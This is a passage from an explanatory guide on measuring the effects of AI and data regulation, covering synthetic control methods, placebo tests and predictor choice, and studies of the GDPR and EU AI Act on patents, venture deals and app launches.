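Abadie and colleagues had state cigarette sales from 1970 to 2000, including 19 years before the law. They dropped four states that started their own tobacco programmes, seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia, leaving 38 donors. Their predictors were cigarette prices, income, the share of young people, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. Only five states received any weight: Utah (33 percent), Nevada (23), Montana (20), Colorado (16) and Connecticut (7).

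| Packs sold per person | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

The average of the donor states would have been a bad comparison. Californians were already giving up cigarettes faster than other Americans, so a researcher using that average might have credited the law with a trend that began before it. Synthetic California had the same decline before the law. After 1988, sales in California fell below those in synthetic California, and Abadie and colleagues estimate that the programme cut annual sales by almost 20 packs per person on average through 2000, or about 25 percent. By 2000 the gap was about 26 packs per person.

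An earlier regression study compared California with the rest of the country and found a reduction of about 14 packs by 1997, compared with 24 for the synthetic control. Part of the difference is probably because the earlier study kept states such as Massachusetts and Florida in its comparison group. Those states had copied California's approach, so the comparison group also showed some of the law's effect.

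The estimate covers the whole package of tax, advertising and local bans, not any one of them.

### Could chance have produced the gap?

Statewide data on cigarette sales have no sampling error, but the synthetic California could still have been a bad forecast. Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests to find out how bad such forecasts tend to be. They pretended that each of the 38 donors in turn had passed the law in 1988, put California into the donor pool, and repeated the analysis. None of these states had a large tobacco programme, so their gaps show how far a state can drift from its synthetic version without one.

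The raw gaps are not quite comparable, because the method fits some states badly even before the law. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other donor in every year of that period, so no average of other states can match it. The average squared error before 1988 was 3,437 for New Hampshire and about 3 for California. A large gap in New Hampshire after 1988 would therefore mean very little.

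Dividing each state's error after the rule by its error before the rule deals with this:

ratio = average squared gap after the rule / average squared gap before the rule

California's ratio was about 130, which corresponds to a typical error of under 2 packs before the law and about 20 after it. The p-value is the share of all places, including the regulated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the regulated place's. California's ratio was the largest of the 39, so its p-value is 1/39, or 0.026.

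With J donors, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1 / (J + 1). With three donors the minimum is 1/4, and a p-value of 0.05 requires at least nineteen. In the small example above, the fit was perfect and the rule appeared to lower the outcome by 3 points, but with two donors the lowest possible p-value was 1/3. Abadie and colleagues discarded every donor whose pre-rule error was more than twice California's, which left nineteen. California still had the largest fall, so the p-value was 0.05, the lowest possible with that many donors.

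The p-value is also easy to misread. It would be the probability of such an extreme result under a law with no effect only if the law had been assigned to a state at random. Voters and legislators choose laws deliberately, so the p-value is better read as a ranking: California's departure from its forecast was the largest of 39. The placebo is sometimes hard to define. For a placebo test in the German reunification study, for example, Abadie asks which country France would have reunified with.

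Researchers can also change the date instead of the place. When they pretended that German reunification had happened in 1980, the synthetic West Germany kept tracking the real one until about 1990, when the two diverged. This result is reassuring, but the test uses up ten years of data from before reunification.

### Do AI data meet the conditions?

**Synthetic control needs a long and stable period before the rule.** ChatGPT, which made generative AI a mass product, appeared at the end of November 2022, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. That leaves 32 months of data, or ten full quarters, compared with 19 years of data on California's cigarette sales. SB 53 took effect five months after the EU's duties, which leaves 37 months.

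With so few periods, even an excellent fit may be due to chance. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives an extreme example with a single pre-rule period. The regulated place has a true average of 1, every donor has a true average of 0, and all fluctuate randomly around their averages. Given enough donors, some will happen to be high in that one period, and the software can combine them into a perfect match. In later periods those donors return to their average, so the synthetic control falls to about 0 while the regulated place stays at about 1. The researcher then reports an effect of about 1, even though the rule did nothing.

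Abadie notes that a larger donor pool increases this risk when the pre-rule period is short, because more combinations can match by accident. An AI researcher needs at least nineteen donors to reach significance at the 5 percent level, but having only ten quarters of data is a reason to use fewer.

Weekly or monthly figures provide more observations, but are noisier and still cover the same two and a half years. Some series, such as patents and venture investment, go back much further, but fitting to them is only useful if the places that moved together before 2022 kept moving together afterwards. A country that resembled Germany when AI meant industrial robots and image recognition may not resemble it now.

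**Synthetic control needs a regulated place within the range of its donors.** Few economies resemble the EU. A researcher can adjust for size by using shares or amounts per head, but still needs donors that are rich economies without a comparable law. South Korea has its own act, and Japan's law, though much softer, also counts as a treatment, so neither is a suitable donor. If six suitable countries remained, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/7, or about 0.14. Splitting the EU into its 27 member states would add regulated places but no donors.

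California poses the same problem for frontier AI that New Hampshire does for cigarettes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so no mix of other states can reproduce the number of leading models its companies release. Researchers sometimes respond by comparing yearly changes instead of levels. This can help, but it magnifies noise. If the shocks in successive years are independent, the change has twice the variance of the level.

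Being inside the range isn't always enough. Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* points out that the relationship between the predictors and the outcome must also be roughly linear. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again at the end. Suppose that a country where half of all companies use AI gains 10 points in a year, while countries at 10 percent and 90 percent each gain 4. An equal mix of the last two matches the first country's level but predicts a gain of 4, so a rule with no effect would seem to have raised adoption by 6 points. Data going back well before the rule would expose the mismatch, because the mix would have grown too slowly in earlier years too.

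**No anticipation.** The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If companies started to prepare then, there is no period in which generative AI in Europe was unaffected by the Act. Abadie advises moving the start date back to before anyone could have reacted. This does little harm in synthetic control, because the method estimates a separate effect for each period, and the early effects can be zero. But moving the start to January 2024, the beginning of the year the EU adopted the Act, would leave only 13 months of pre-rule data after ChatGPT's release.

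Synthetic control assumes **no spillover**, meaning that the rule doesn't affect the donors. In the tobacco study, anti-smoking attitudes could have spread from California to other states, which would make the estimated effect too small. Smuggling could have made it too large, since the sales figures come from tax records and leave out untaxed packs. AI companies often sell one model worldwide, so a change they make for the EU can reach every donor at once.

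Synthetic control also requires that no other shock hit the regulated place alone during the same years. This can be hard to satisfy. Several studies have used the method to estimate the effects of the yearly dividend that Alaska has paid its residents since 1982, but Pickett and colleagues point out that the state had also rewritten its tax code in 1975 and abolished its income tax in 1980, in the middle of an oil boom. Europe's AI rules likewise arrived alongside other new digital laws. A shock to one donor matters too, because a synthetic control often relies on four or five places. Researchers can remove each of them in turn to check whether the result holds, as it did in the German study.

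Even when all five conditions hold, the effect has to be large compared with the outcome's ordinary swings to be detectable. A drop of 20 packs stood out because the synthetic California had rarely differed from the real one by more than a few packs. AI investment in a medium-sized country can double because one company raised money, which makes a regulation's effect on it harder to detect.

The method suits some of the smaller AI laws better, such as the restrictions on algorithms in health insurance that Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed in 2025. The outcome would be the share of treatments that insurers refuse, which exists with or without generative AI. If regulators had ten or fifteen years of comparable refusal rates, a researcher could build a synthetic Nebraska from the states that still have no such rule, of which there might well be more than nineteen.

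### What newer versions can repair

Several variants each relax a condition of the method. *Augmented synthetic control* is for cases where no weighted average of the donors fits well. The original papers advise against using synthetic control in such cases, but *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) proposes building the best synthetic control available, then using a regression fitted to the donors to correct for the remaining mismatch.

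Suppose the regulated state stood at 30 before the rule and its synthetic version at 26, and after the rule the state is 5 points above the synthetic version. In a regression across the donors, places that were one point higher before the rule tend to be 1.5 points higher afterwards. The initial mismatch of 4 would account for 1.5 × 4 = 6 points, so the corrected effect is 5 − 6 = −1. If the slope were 1 instead of 1.5, the corrected effect would be +1. When the mismatch is large, the corrected effect depends mostly on the regression, which is extrapolating to a place unlike any of the donors.

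*Synthetic difference-in-differences*, which Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, weights the earlier time periods as well as the donors. According to Abadie, it also corrects for stable differences between the regulated place and its synthetic version, much as ordinary difference-in-differences does. The regulated place's outcome can therefore be far above every donor's, as long as the gap stays constant.

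The small example shows the drawback of this flexibility. Adding 20 to every figure for the regulated state makes them 30, 34, 38 and then 40. An equal mix of the two donors still moves in parallel with the state before the rule, 20 points lower, and the estimate is still −3. But each donor alone now fits just as well. A, 24 points lower, gives an estimate of −2, and B, 16 points lower, gives −4. When levels don't have to match, the pre-rule data no longer determine how to weight the donors, so the weights have to be set by some other criterion.

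*Conformal inference*, in the version by Victor Chernozhukov, Kaspar Wüthrich and Yinchu Zhu, works with few donors because it makes comparisons across time. The researcher assumes that the rule had no effect, fits the synthetic control to all periods on that assumption, and checks whether the gap after the rule is unusually large compared with the gaps before it. With one period after the rule and T periods in total, the smallest possible p-value is 1/T. Ten quarters of data before the EU's duties and one after would give 1/11, or about 0.09. Monthly data over the same span would give 1/33, or about 0.03.

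However, the test assumes that gaps from different periods would be interchangeable if the rule had no effect. That is doubtful for an industry that changed so much between 2023 and 2025.

If companies spent the pre-rule period preparing for the law, none of these variants can recover what that period would have looked like otherwise. They also cannot supply an unaffected donor when the law reached every candidate, or separate the rule's effect from that of another shock that hit the same place at the same time.

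### Choosing predictors to get a result

Synthetic control is attractive partly because software picks the comparison, but the researcher still picks the predictors. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) tested how much this choice lets researchers cherry-pick results. They simulated data in which the treatment had no effect and analysed each data set in seven ways, all common in published work. Some analyses used every pre-rule value of the outcome as a predictor, or every second one, while others used only the average, or only the first, middle and last values.

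A test at the 5 percent level should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With 12 pre-rule periods, the chance that at least one of the seven analyses gave a false alarm was as high as 14 percent, and with 400 periods it was still about 13 percent. In a similar exercise using actual data on wages and employment, with 20 US states at a time and 12 years before an imaginary law, the chance ranged from 13 to 26 percent. Keeping only the analyses with a good pre-rule fit did not reliably solve the problem.

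More data helped so little because some of the seven analyses ignore most of it. The method is supposed to match the ups and downs of a series, which an average doesn't show. In one set of simulations with 12 periods, the analysis that used only the average put more than 80 percent of the weight on the wrong donors. The analysis that used three values misplaced over 45 percent, and those that used more of the series misplaced between 23 and 32 percent.

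Ferman and colleagues then reanalysed published studies. For a study of how oil discoveries affected income in Ecuador, they ran fourteen versions of the analysis, all with a good fit. Two gave significant results, though the original author had used neither. For California's tobacco programme, every version with a good fit showed a similar fall in sales, but the p-values ranged from 0.026 to 0.077. A test that combined the versions with the closest fit gave a p-value of 0.077, or 3/39. The fall in smoking therefore holds up well, but California's first place among the 39 states depends on the choice of predictors.

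Other choices are built into the software, and users may not notice them. Pickett and colleagues point out that the standard packages for R and Stata, two popular statistics programs, set the importance of predictors differently by default. Results can also depend on how a researcher codes a variable such as education. Analysts often leave out one category because the others imply it. In an ordinary regression, it makes no difference which category they omit, but in a numerical example from Pickett and colleagues, changing the omitted category moves another predictor's share of the total importance from 25 percent to 46 percent.

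Ferman and colleagues recommend using many pre-rule values of the outcome, reporting several versions, and judging significance with a single test that combines them. Statisticians have also tried to narrow the choice of versions. *Predictor Selection for Synthetic Controls* (2022) studies how to select predictors, and *A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls* (2023) proposes an estimator partly to give researchers less room to search among versions.

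Researchers disagree about the role of the other predictors, such as income or cigarette prices. Including every past value of the outcome leaves these predictors with little or no influence. Some statisticians consider this harmless because a long matching history already reflects them. Pickett and colleagues object that in a short series, these predictors may be the only protection against matching on noise. That objection seems right for AI, with ten quarters of data. A sensible study would report one version with these predictors and another with the full outcome history, and treat a large difference between them as a warning.

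The strongest safeguard is to choose the donors, predictors and weights before the results exist. The weights depend only on pre-rule data, so Abadie suggests that researchers publish them before the outcomes are known, or even before the rule takes effect. It is too late to do this for rules already in force, but the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and the audits in Illinois start in January 2028. A researcher could publish the donors, predictors and provisional weights for either of them now, with a fixed date for the final update.

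## What have studies of Europe's rules found, and what else could explain it?

Europe adopted broad digital rules earlier than most places, so much of the evidence on their effects comes from there. Nearly all of it concerns innovation. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, named regulation as one of the main reasons Europe lags in competitiveness, and technology executives often say the same. A few researchers have tested this claim on the AI Act itself. Others have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018, so they have years of data that aren't yet available for the AI Act.

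### Patents after three European policies

The broadest test, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a climate programme the European Commission announced in December 2019. It compares the average number of applications per year before and after each policy, in the technology that the policy targets. For the AI Act, the sample is about 102,000 patents on machine learning, neural networks and related methods.

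| Policy and technology | Years compared | EU | US | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy and security | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| AI Act: core AI | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

European patenting grew in all three cases, and Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the policies suppressed innovation. But growth is very weak evidence for that in a booming field. Suppose Europe's AI patents would have risen from 100 to 220 without the law, and the law prevented a tenth of those 220. Patents would still have risen to 198, a 98 percent increase, which is almost exactly the growth in the table. Comparing Europe with other places is more informative, but the result depends on the place. Europe's growth in AI patents was 19 percentage points higher than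 the US's and 4 points lower than the rest of the world's.

Privacy patents look worse for Europe, so Tomić and Dragičević repeat the comparison with patents they consider high-quality. These grew by 71 percent in the EU and 44 percent in the US, which reverses the ranking. They count a patent as high-quality if it has applicants from more than one country or at least three inventors. A joint application from a French and a German company therefore always qualifies, but one from a Californian and a Texan company qualifies only if it has at least three inventors. European research grants often require partners from several countries, so the EU's growth may partly reflect funding for cooperation rather than better inventions.

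The AI Act row has a more basic problem, because its "after" period is the single year 2021. The Commission proposed the Act in April of that year, and legislators adopted it three years later, after changing it a great deal. According to Fudan University, legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the later negotiations, once ChatGPT had made the subject unavoidable. Patents from 2021 can therefore show, at most, how companies reacted to a draft. Even that overstates what they can show, because a company applies for a patent near the end of a research project, and many of the projects behind these applications must have begun before the draft appeared.

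### A synthetic EU

Tomić and Dragičević also build a synthetic EU, a weighted average of non-EU countries that matches the EU's earlier record. The donor pool has eleven members: the US, Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Israel, Canada, Australia, the UK, Norway and Taiwan.

| Policy | Synthetic EU | Typical error before (points) | Estimated effect (points) | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
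| GDPR | US 70%, Japan 30% | 3.0 | −4.6 | 3 of 12 | 0.25 |
| Green Deal | US 100% | 12.2 | +12.4 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| AI Act | US 50%, UK 22%, South Korea 19%, Switzerland 10% | 5.0 | +3.8 | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |

(The outcome is a share of patents. The paper gives the errors as 0.030, 0.122 and 0.050, and the table reads these as shares too, so that 0.030 is 3 points.)

None of the effects is statistically significant, and none could have been at the usual 5 percent level, because with eleven donors the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08. The AI Act's estimated effect is also smaller than the typical error before the proposal, and the Green Deal's is about the same size as its error. Tomić and Dragičević themselves discount both results, the Green Deal's because of the poor fit and the AI Act's because it rests on one year. The GDPR estimate is about one and a half times the earlier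 error, compared with about eleven times for California's tobacco programme.

The donor pool also contains two countries that had the GDPR. The UK applied it as a member state in 2018 and kept most of it after leaving, and Norway adopted it through its agreement with the EU. Neither has any weight in the synthetic EU for the GDPR, so they don't affect the estimate of −4.6. But both serve as placebos, a role meant for countries without the law. Without them the pool shrinks to nine countries, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.10.

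### What the 2 percent refers to

The most quotable figure in the paper is that regulation explains about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the US. It comes from a regression on 33 countries over 19 years, or 627 observations, that relates research spending as a share of GDP to six factors. In this kind of decomposition, the share of the gap that a factor explains is

effect of the factor × (US value − EU value) / (US research share − EU research share)

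Regulation's estimated share is 1.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7. Fragmented capital markets have a share of 51 percent, the mix of industries 48 percent and public research spending 34 percent. The six shares add up to about 155 percent, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors.

This figure comes from a regression that measures regulation with the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which scores how far a country's general rules restrict competition, for instance through licences and state ownership. It doesn't estimate the effect of the GDPR or the AI Act, and a country could adopt the whole AI Act and keep roughly the same score. The regression also uses public research spending to explain a total that includes it. Venture capital is a separate factor in the regression and accounts for 12 percent of the gap. If a law scared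 off investors and research fell as a result, the decomposition would attribute the fall to a shortage of venture capital, not to regulation.

Total research spending is a simpler check. It rose in the EU from 2.13 percent of GDP in 2018–20 to 2.22 percent in 2021–23, and in the US from 3.21 to 3.55 percent. The gap between the two has widened since 2005, and Tomić and Dragičević see no acceleration when any of the three policies was introduced. The lack of acceleration is decent evidence against a large, sudden effect on the whole economy. An effect confined to AI could easily be too small to see in a total that also includes research on drugs, cars and aircraft.

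They also test the claim that Europe is losing its AI researchers to America. In every year from 2018 to 2022, patents with US inventors and European applicants outnumbered the reverse, by between 22 and 47. However, patent records give an inventor's address at the time, so a researcher who moved from Paris to San Francisco and joined a company there counts as an American inventor at an American firm. The test therefore leaves out researchers who left Europe for American firms.

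### Venture deals after the GDPR

Studies of venture capital have found less favorable results. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found that young European technology companies did worse than American ones after GDPR took effect. To see which investors pulled back, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in the April 2025 version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, applied difference-in-differences to deals from 2014 to 2019. The monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by about 21 percent relative to deals in US companies, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. For EU investors, the estimated falls were 13 and 4.5 percent, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

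US investment fell, but deals that combined US and EU investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly because Americans joined as junior partners. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of that version, gives the increase as 37 percentage points, which would be a far bigger change. It puts the loss of US investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the pullback eased over time.

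The current version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) under the same title, uses a stronger method called a triple difference. It compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the US. An example with invented figures shows what this adds:

| Change in number of deals | Data-heavy industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | −10% | −4% | −6 |
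| US | +5% | +2% | +3 |
| **Triple difference** | | | **−9** |

Comparing only data-heavy industries gives an estimated effect of −10 − 5 = −15 points. But Europe also fell 6 points behind in industries that the law hardly touched, so something else was holding it back. Removing those 6 points leaves an effect of −9 points. In the real data, Jin and colleagues find a relative fall of 19.2 percent in deals with US investors but no European ones.

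This number counts it as a loss when an American fund takes on a European partner and invests the same sum as before, because the deal is no longer all-American. The number is also relative, so it can count one deal twice. Suppose the EU and the US each have 100 deals, and the law makes investors move 10 from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and the US 110, a gap of 20, although Europe lost only 10. Such a spillover onto the comparison group is quite plausible when the same funds invest on both sides of the Atlantic.

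### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on mobile apps by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and launches of new apps fell by 47 percent. Using a model of what users gain from choice, they estimate that the lower rate of launches would eventually cut the value of apps to consumers by 32 percent.

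Launches matter more than withdrawals in this model. A developer knows how many people use an existing app and will withdraw it only if it earns too little to cover the cost of compliance. Nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, so a fall in launches removes future hits along with failures. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches.

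Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google, not the GDPR, had probably removed most of the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it cleared outdated apps from its store for the first time in ten years. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared from the store on one day in late March, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store did not change that spring. It fell later in the year, but it had been falling since 2016.

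The reply is convincing about withdrawals but weaker on launches, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. Something else, such as a market that was already full, might have discouraged developers on both platforms. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching one. These answers suggest that the law had an effect, but they cannot confirm its size.

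### How patents can hold up while deals fall

The patent and venture studies seem to contradict each other, but they mostly report different quantities. Privacy patents show this well. European applications rose by 22.6 percent and American ones by 47.4 percent, so Europe ended at

1.226 / 1.474 = 0.83

of the level it would have reached at the American rate. European privacy patents therefore rose by 23 percent and were also 17 percent below that counterfactual. Tomić and Dragičević emphasise the rise. The venture studies report only relative changes.

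The studies also look at different companies. Established firms with lawyers and research departments file many of the patents, while venture capital goes to young companies. If compliance costs every company €100,000 a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a firm with €1 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with €500,000. Such a law could stop many startups without noticeably reducing patents, at least until those startups would have grown large enough to file some.

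### Reactions to the AI Act before it applied

Research on the AI Act has had to study the effects of its announcement. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compare device approvals, patents and venture funding in medical AI before and after the announcement, over a six-year period. They find no sustained, statistically significant change, except that average values from one OECD source differ between EU and other countries.

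The approvals could hardly have shown a direct effect of the AI Act, because as late as March 2026, AI medical devices needed approval only under the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation, according to DQS, a certification company. That regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, about a month after the AI Act was proposed, so even a sharp drop in approvals could have been due to it instead. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a large effect if the margin of error is wide. For example, an estimate of zero, give or take 25 percent, is compatible with a loss of one device in five.

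*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, found that investors did react to the April 2021 proposal. Around that time, shares in companies with both a large EU presence and fast AI hiring earned higher returns than others. The paper's explanation is that experience with European rules helps a company cope with new ones. If so, these companies gained partly at the expense of less experienced rivals, and their higher returns do not imply that the Act makes the whole industry more valuable.

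In a survey covered by Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, and 60 percent said they had not. Such answers are useful for finding out where rules cause trouble, but they are poor estimates of the rules' effect, because respondents may exaggerate and cannot know what they would have built under other rules.

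### ChatGPT and interest rates

Studies with more recent data must also account for the boom that ChatGPT set off when it appeared nineteen months after the proposal. A comparison of the number of new AI startups in the EU and the US before and after April 2021, with data up to the end of 2023, would include that boom. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, find that after ChatGPT's release, American industries with high exposure to generative AI saw 20 percent more startup formation than those with low exposure. The effect was visible from the first quarter of 2023 and kept growing.

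If the boom lifted AI startups from 100 to 120 in the US but only from 100 to 108 in Europe, where venture capital is scarcer, Europe would end at 90 percent of the American level. The researcher would report that the AI Act had reduced the number of AI startups in Europe by a tenth, even if the Act had no effect.

A simple check is to end the data in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, since it cannot have caused a gap that already existed. A gap that opens only in 2023 is harder to attribute to the law, though founders may take a year or two to respond to one. The researcher can then compare groups of European startups that all had access to ChatGPT, such as those that make recruitment software, which the Act treats as high-risk, and those that use AI in video games, which it mostly doesn't regulate.

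Interest rates rose steeply in both Europe and the United States in 2022 and 2023, which made venture capital harder to find. Difference-in-differences removes this shock only if it affected both places equally, and European startups may have suffered more because they depend on foreign investors. Researchers can test for this by examining an outcome that interest rates affect and the AI Act does not, such as funding for European furniture or food companies. If that funding fell relative to funding for similar American companies by as much as AI funding did, the Act is probably not the cause. Jin and colleagues' study of the GDPR uses the less data-heavy industries for this kind of check.

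### Subsidies that came with the rules

The EU spent money on AI while writing rules for it. Tomić and Dragičević point to the Chips Act, worth €43 billion, and to about €15.3 billion for digital technology, industry and space in the Horizon Europe research programme. If AI patents rose, the money might have caused the rise and hidden a loss from the rules. Tomić and Dragičević put subsidies and regulation into the same regression but could not separate their effects, because the two variables had a correlation above 0.95.

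The standard formula shows how serious this is. When two causes have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

If the correlation between rules and subsidies is 0.95, the variance of the estimate is about 10 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the margin of error is more than three times as wide. More years of data will not help much if rules and subsidies keep rising together. Tomić and Dragičević therefore regard the GDPR, which had no matching subsidy programme, as their cleanest case.

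Dates can rule out some of the overlap between rules and subsidies. The Chips Act became law in September 2023, so its money cannot have paid for patents from 2021. To separate the rest, researchers need cases where rules and subsidies don't vary together. The AI Act applies to every company in the EU that does the same thing, but only some applicants get grants. Comparing companies that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one would isolate the effect of the money, because both groups are subject to the same law.

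### Trends that were already under way

Europe's performance relative to other regions may already have been changing before a rule arrived. To check, Tomić and Dragičević moved each policy's date back by three years. They found no effect at the GDPR's false date, but they did find one at the AI Act's, which they attribute to companies expecting regulation. An equally good explanation is that European AI patents were already growing faster for other reasons, in which case the 2021 result reflects the same trend.

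They also checked outcomes that the policies should not affect. The AI Act had no apparent effect on green patents, but the GDPR did seem to have one, with a t-statistic of 2.29, just past the usual threshold for significance. A privacy law has no obvious influence on green technology, so the result could be chance, since a paper that runs dozens of tests will get some false positives, or something else may have changed European patenting around 2018. A separate test for earlier trends also raised concerns about the GDPR, which is the paper's cleanest case.

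The choice of comparison group can also distort an estimate. The synthetic EU used to study the GDPR gets 70 percent of its weight from the US, so a boom in American privacy patents with purely domestic causes would look like a European decline. Rebuilding the synthetic EU without the US in the donor pool would test for this. If the estimate of −4.6 points shrank to zero, it would mainly reflect what happened in the US. If no mix of the remaining countries could match the EU's record before the GDPR, the study would in effect be an ordinary comparison of the EU with the US.

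When trends differ and nobody can say exactly why, a researcher can still put bounds on the damage. Let d be the largest amount by which the two places drifted apart in any year before the rule, t the number of years since, and M how much worse the drift may have become. The true effect then lies within

estimate ± M × d × t

Suppose the estimate after two years is −12 percent and the earlier drift never exceeded 3 points a year. If the drift got no worse (M = 1), the effect is between −18 and −6 percent, before allowing for sampling error. If the drift could have doubled (M = 2), the range reaches zero. Doubling may have been unlikely between 2018 and 2019, but it was entirely possible for AI between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released.

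### Reactions that come too early

An estimate of a rule's effect can be too small or too large when companies act in anticipation of it. If they adapt before the rule applies, the "before" period already includes part of the effect, so the estimate is too small. If they rush to launch products before the deadline, there are unusually many launches before it and unusually few in the months after, so the estimate is too large.

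Apps illustrate the first case. Developers launched about 200,000 a quarter on each platform until mid-2017, and about half as many by late 2018. The decline started before the GDPR began to apply. If launches had already fallen to 150,000 by the time it applied, a study starting then would find a fall of a third, while one starting in mid-2017 would find a fall of a half. The earlier start captures developers' early reaction to the law, but it also allows more time for other events to affect launches.

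Janßen and colleagues explain why launches should react first. The developer of a new app expects to earn money from it over several years, so a law that is two years away already reduces its value. The owner of an existing app has no reason to withdraw it until the law applies. A fall in launches followed by a jump in withdrawals on the day itself would therefore fit a law that everyone saw coming. (Google's purge spoils the second half of the test.)

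It is hard to choose a date for when companies started to react to the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević counted 17 EU policy documents on AI between 2005 and 2023, and found that patents followed the running total much more closely than they followed a variable that simply switches on in 2021. They conclude that companies responded to growing signs that rules and support were coming. But governments also publish more about a technology when it is booming, so the patents may have prompted the documents.

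Two checks help to tell anticipation of a rule from an older trend. The first is timing, since a change that began in 2016 is unlikely to be a response to a draft from 2021. The second is whether the reaction is strongest where the rule would have the most effect, as it should be if people are anticipating the rule. The share-price study passes this second check, because the returns in April 2021 differed more for high-risk AI, which the draft singled out.

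The recent postponement of the high-risk rules makes early reactions even harder to account for. Companies that expected the rules in August 2026 may already have spent money on compliance. A study that uses December 2027 as the start date would count that spending in the "before" period and underestimate the cost of the rules.

### Changes in what the data include

The way researchers collect their data can also create an apparent effect. Janßen and colleagues had no complete list of apps. They discovered new ones when Google recommended them alongside apps they already knew. They found 44 percent of the apps in the quarter the apps launched and another 26 percent in the following quarter.

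Suppose developers launch 100,000 apps every quarter. By the end of the study, the researchers would have found only 44,000 apps from the last quarter and 70,000 from the one before, so launches would seem to be falling sharply. To give each quarter the same amount of time, they can count only the apps they found in the quarter of launch, which comes to 44,000 every time. Janßen and colleagues did this and also checked their totals against an independent tracking service.

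Data on AI startups will need similar care. Databases often add young companies late, so counts for the most recent years are always too low. A company may also have called itself a software firm in 2021 and an AI company by 2023. If American companies adopted the AI label faster than European ones, the US would appear to have gained startups when existing companies had only changed their descriptions. Researchers can avoid this labeling problem by classifying every company from its description at the time of founding, or by using official business registrations, whose coverage doesn't depend on whether AI is in fashion.

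### Innovation and safety

The best-supported finding on innovation is that American investors probably made fewer solo deals in data-dependent European companies after the GDPR. The triple difference removes most of the shocks that hit Europe as a whole, and the finding is consistent with earlier versions of the research. The effect on total funding is less certain because joint deals replaced some of the lost ones. The fall in app launches is plausible evidence of harm to innovation, but its size is doubtful, and the disappearance of a third of existing apps probably had more to do with Google than with the law. The patent figures make a collapse of European innovation very unlikely, but a moderate loss is still possible.

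These results may not carry over to the AI Act. Part of the GDPR's cost came from limits on the use of personal data for advertising. In Janßen and colleagues' survey, 38 percent of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. The AI Act has no close equivalent to those limits, but its high-risk rules will require testing and documentation that the GDPR did not. Nobody has yet shown how any duty in the AI Act affects innovation once it applies.

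The studies contain almost nothing on safety. Janßen and colleagues do record one intended benefit of the GDPR, which is that apps became less intrusive. Apps made fewer requests for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, though part of the decline continued an earlier trend. The study's estimate of consumers' losses leaves out any gain in privacy that users do not notice.

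The research on the AI Act covers patents, approvals, funding and share prices. None of it measures wrong diagnoses, unfair rejections or any other harm the Act is meant to reduce, and no one can yet measure the effect of complying with the high-risk rules. Without such data, even the Act's drawbacks are hard to interpret. For example, the survey that Semafor covered found that developers had removed features, but some of those features may have been dangerous.

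## When does a border make a fair comparison?

No other economy is much like the EU, but many towns are much like a neighboring town. Fort Collins in Colorado and Cheyenne in Wyoming are about an hour apart by road. Employers in both face the same interest rates and national news and much the same regional economy, but different state laws. If hiring changes in Fort Collins when a Colorado law starts, and doesn't change in Cheyenne, the law is a plausible cause. Researchers call this a border design, a form of difference-in-differences in which the comparison group is across the border.

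### The minimum wage studies

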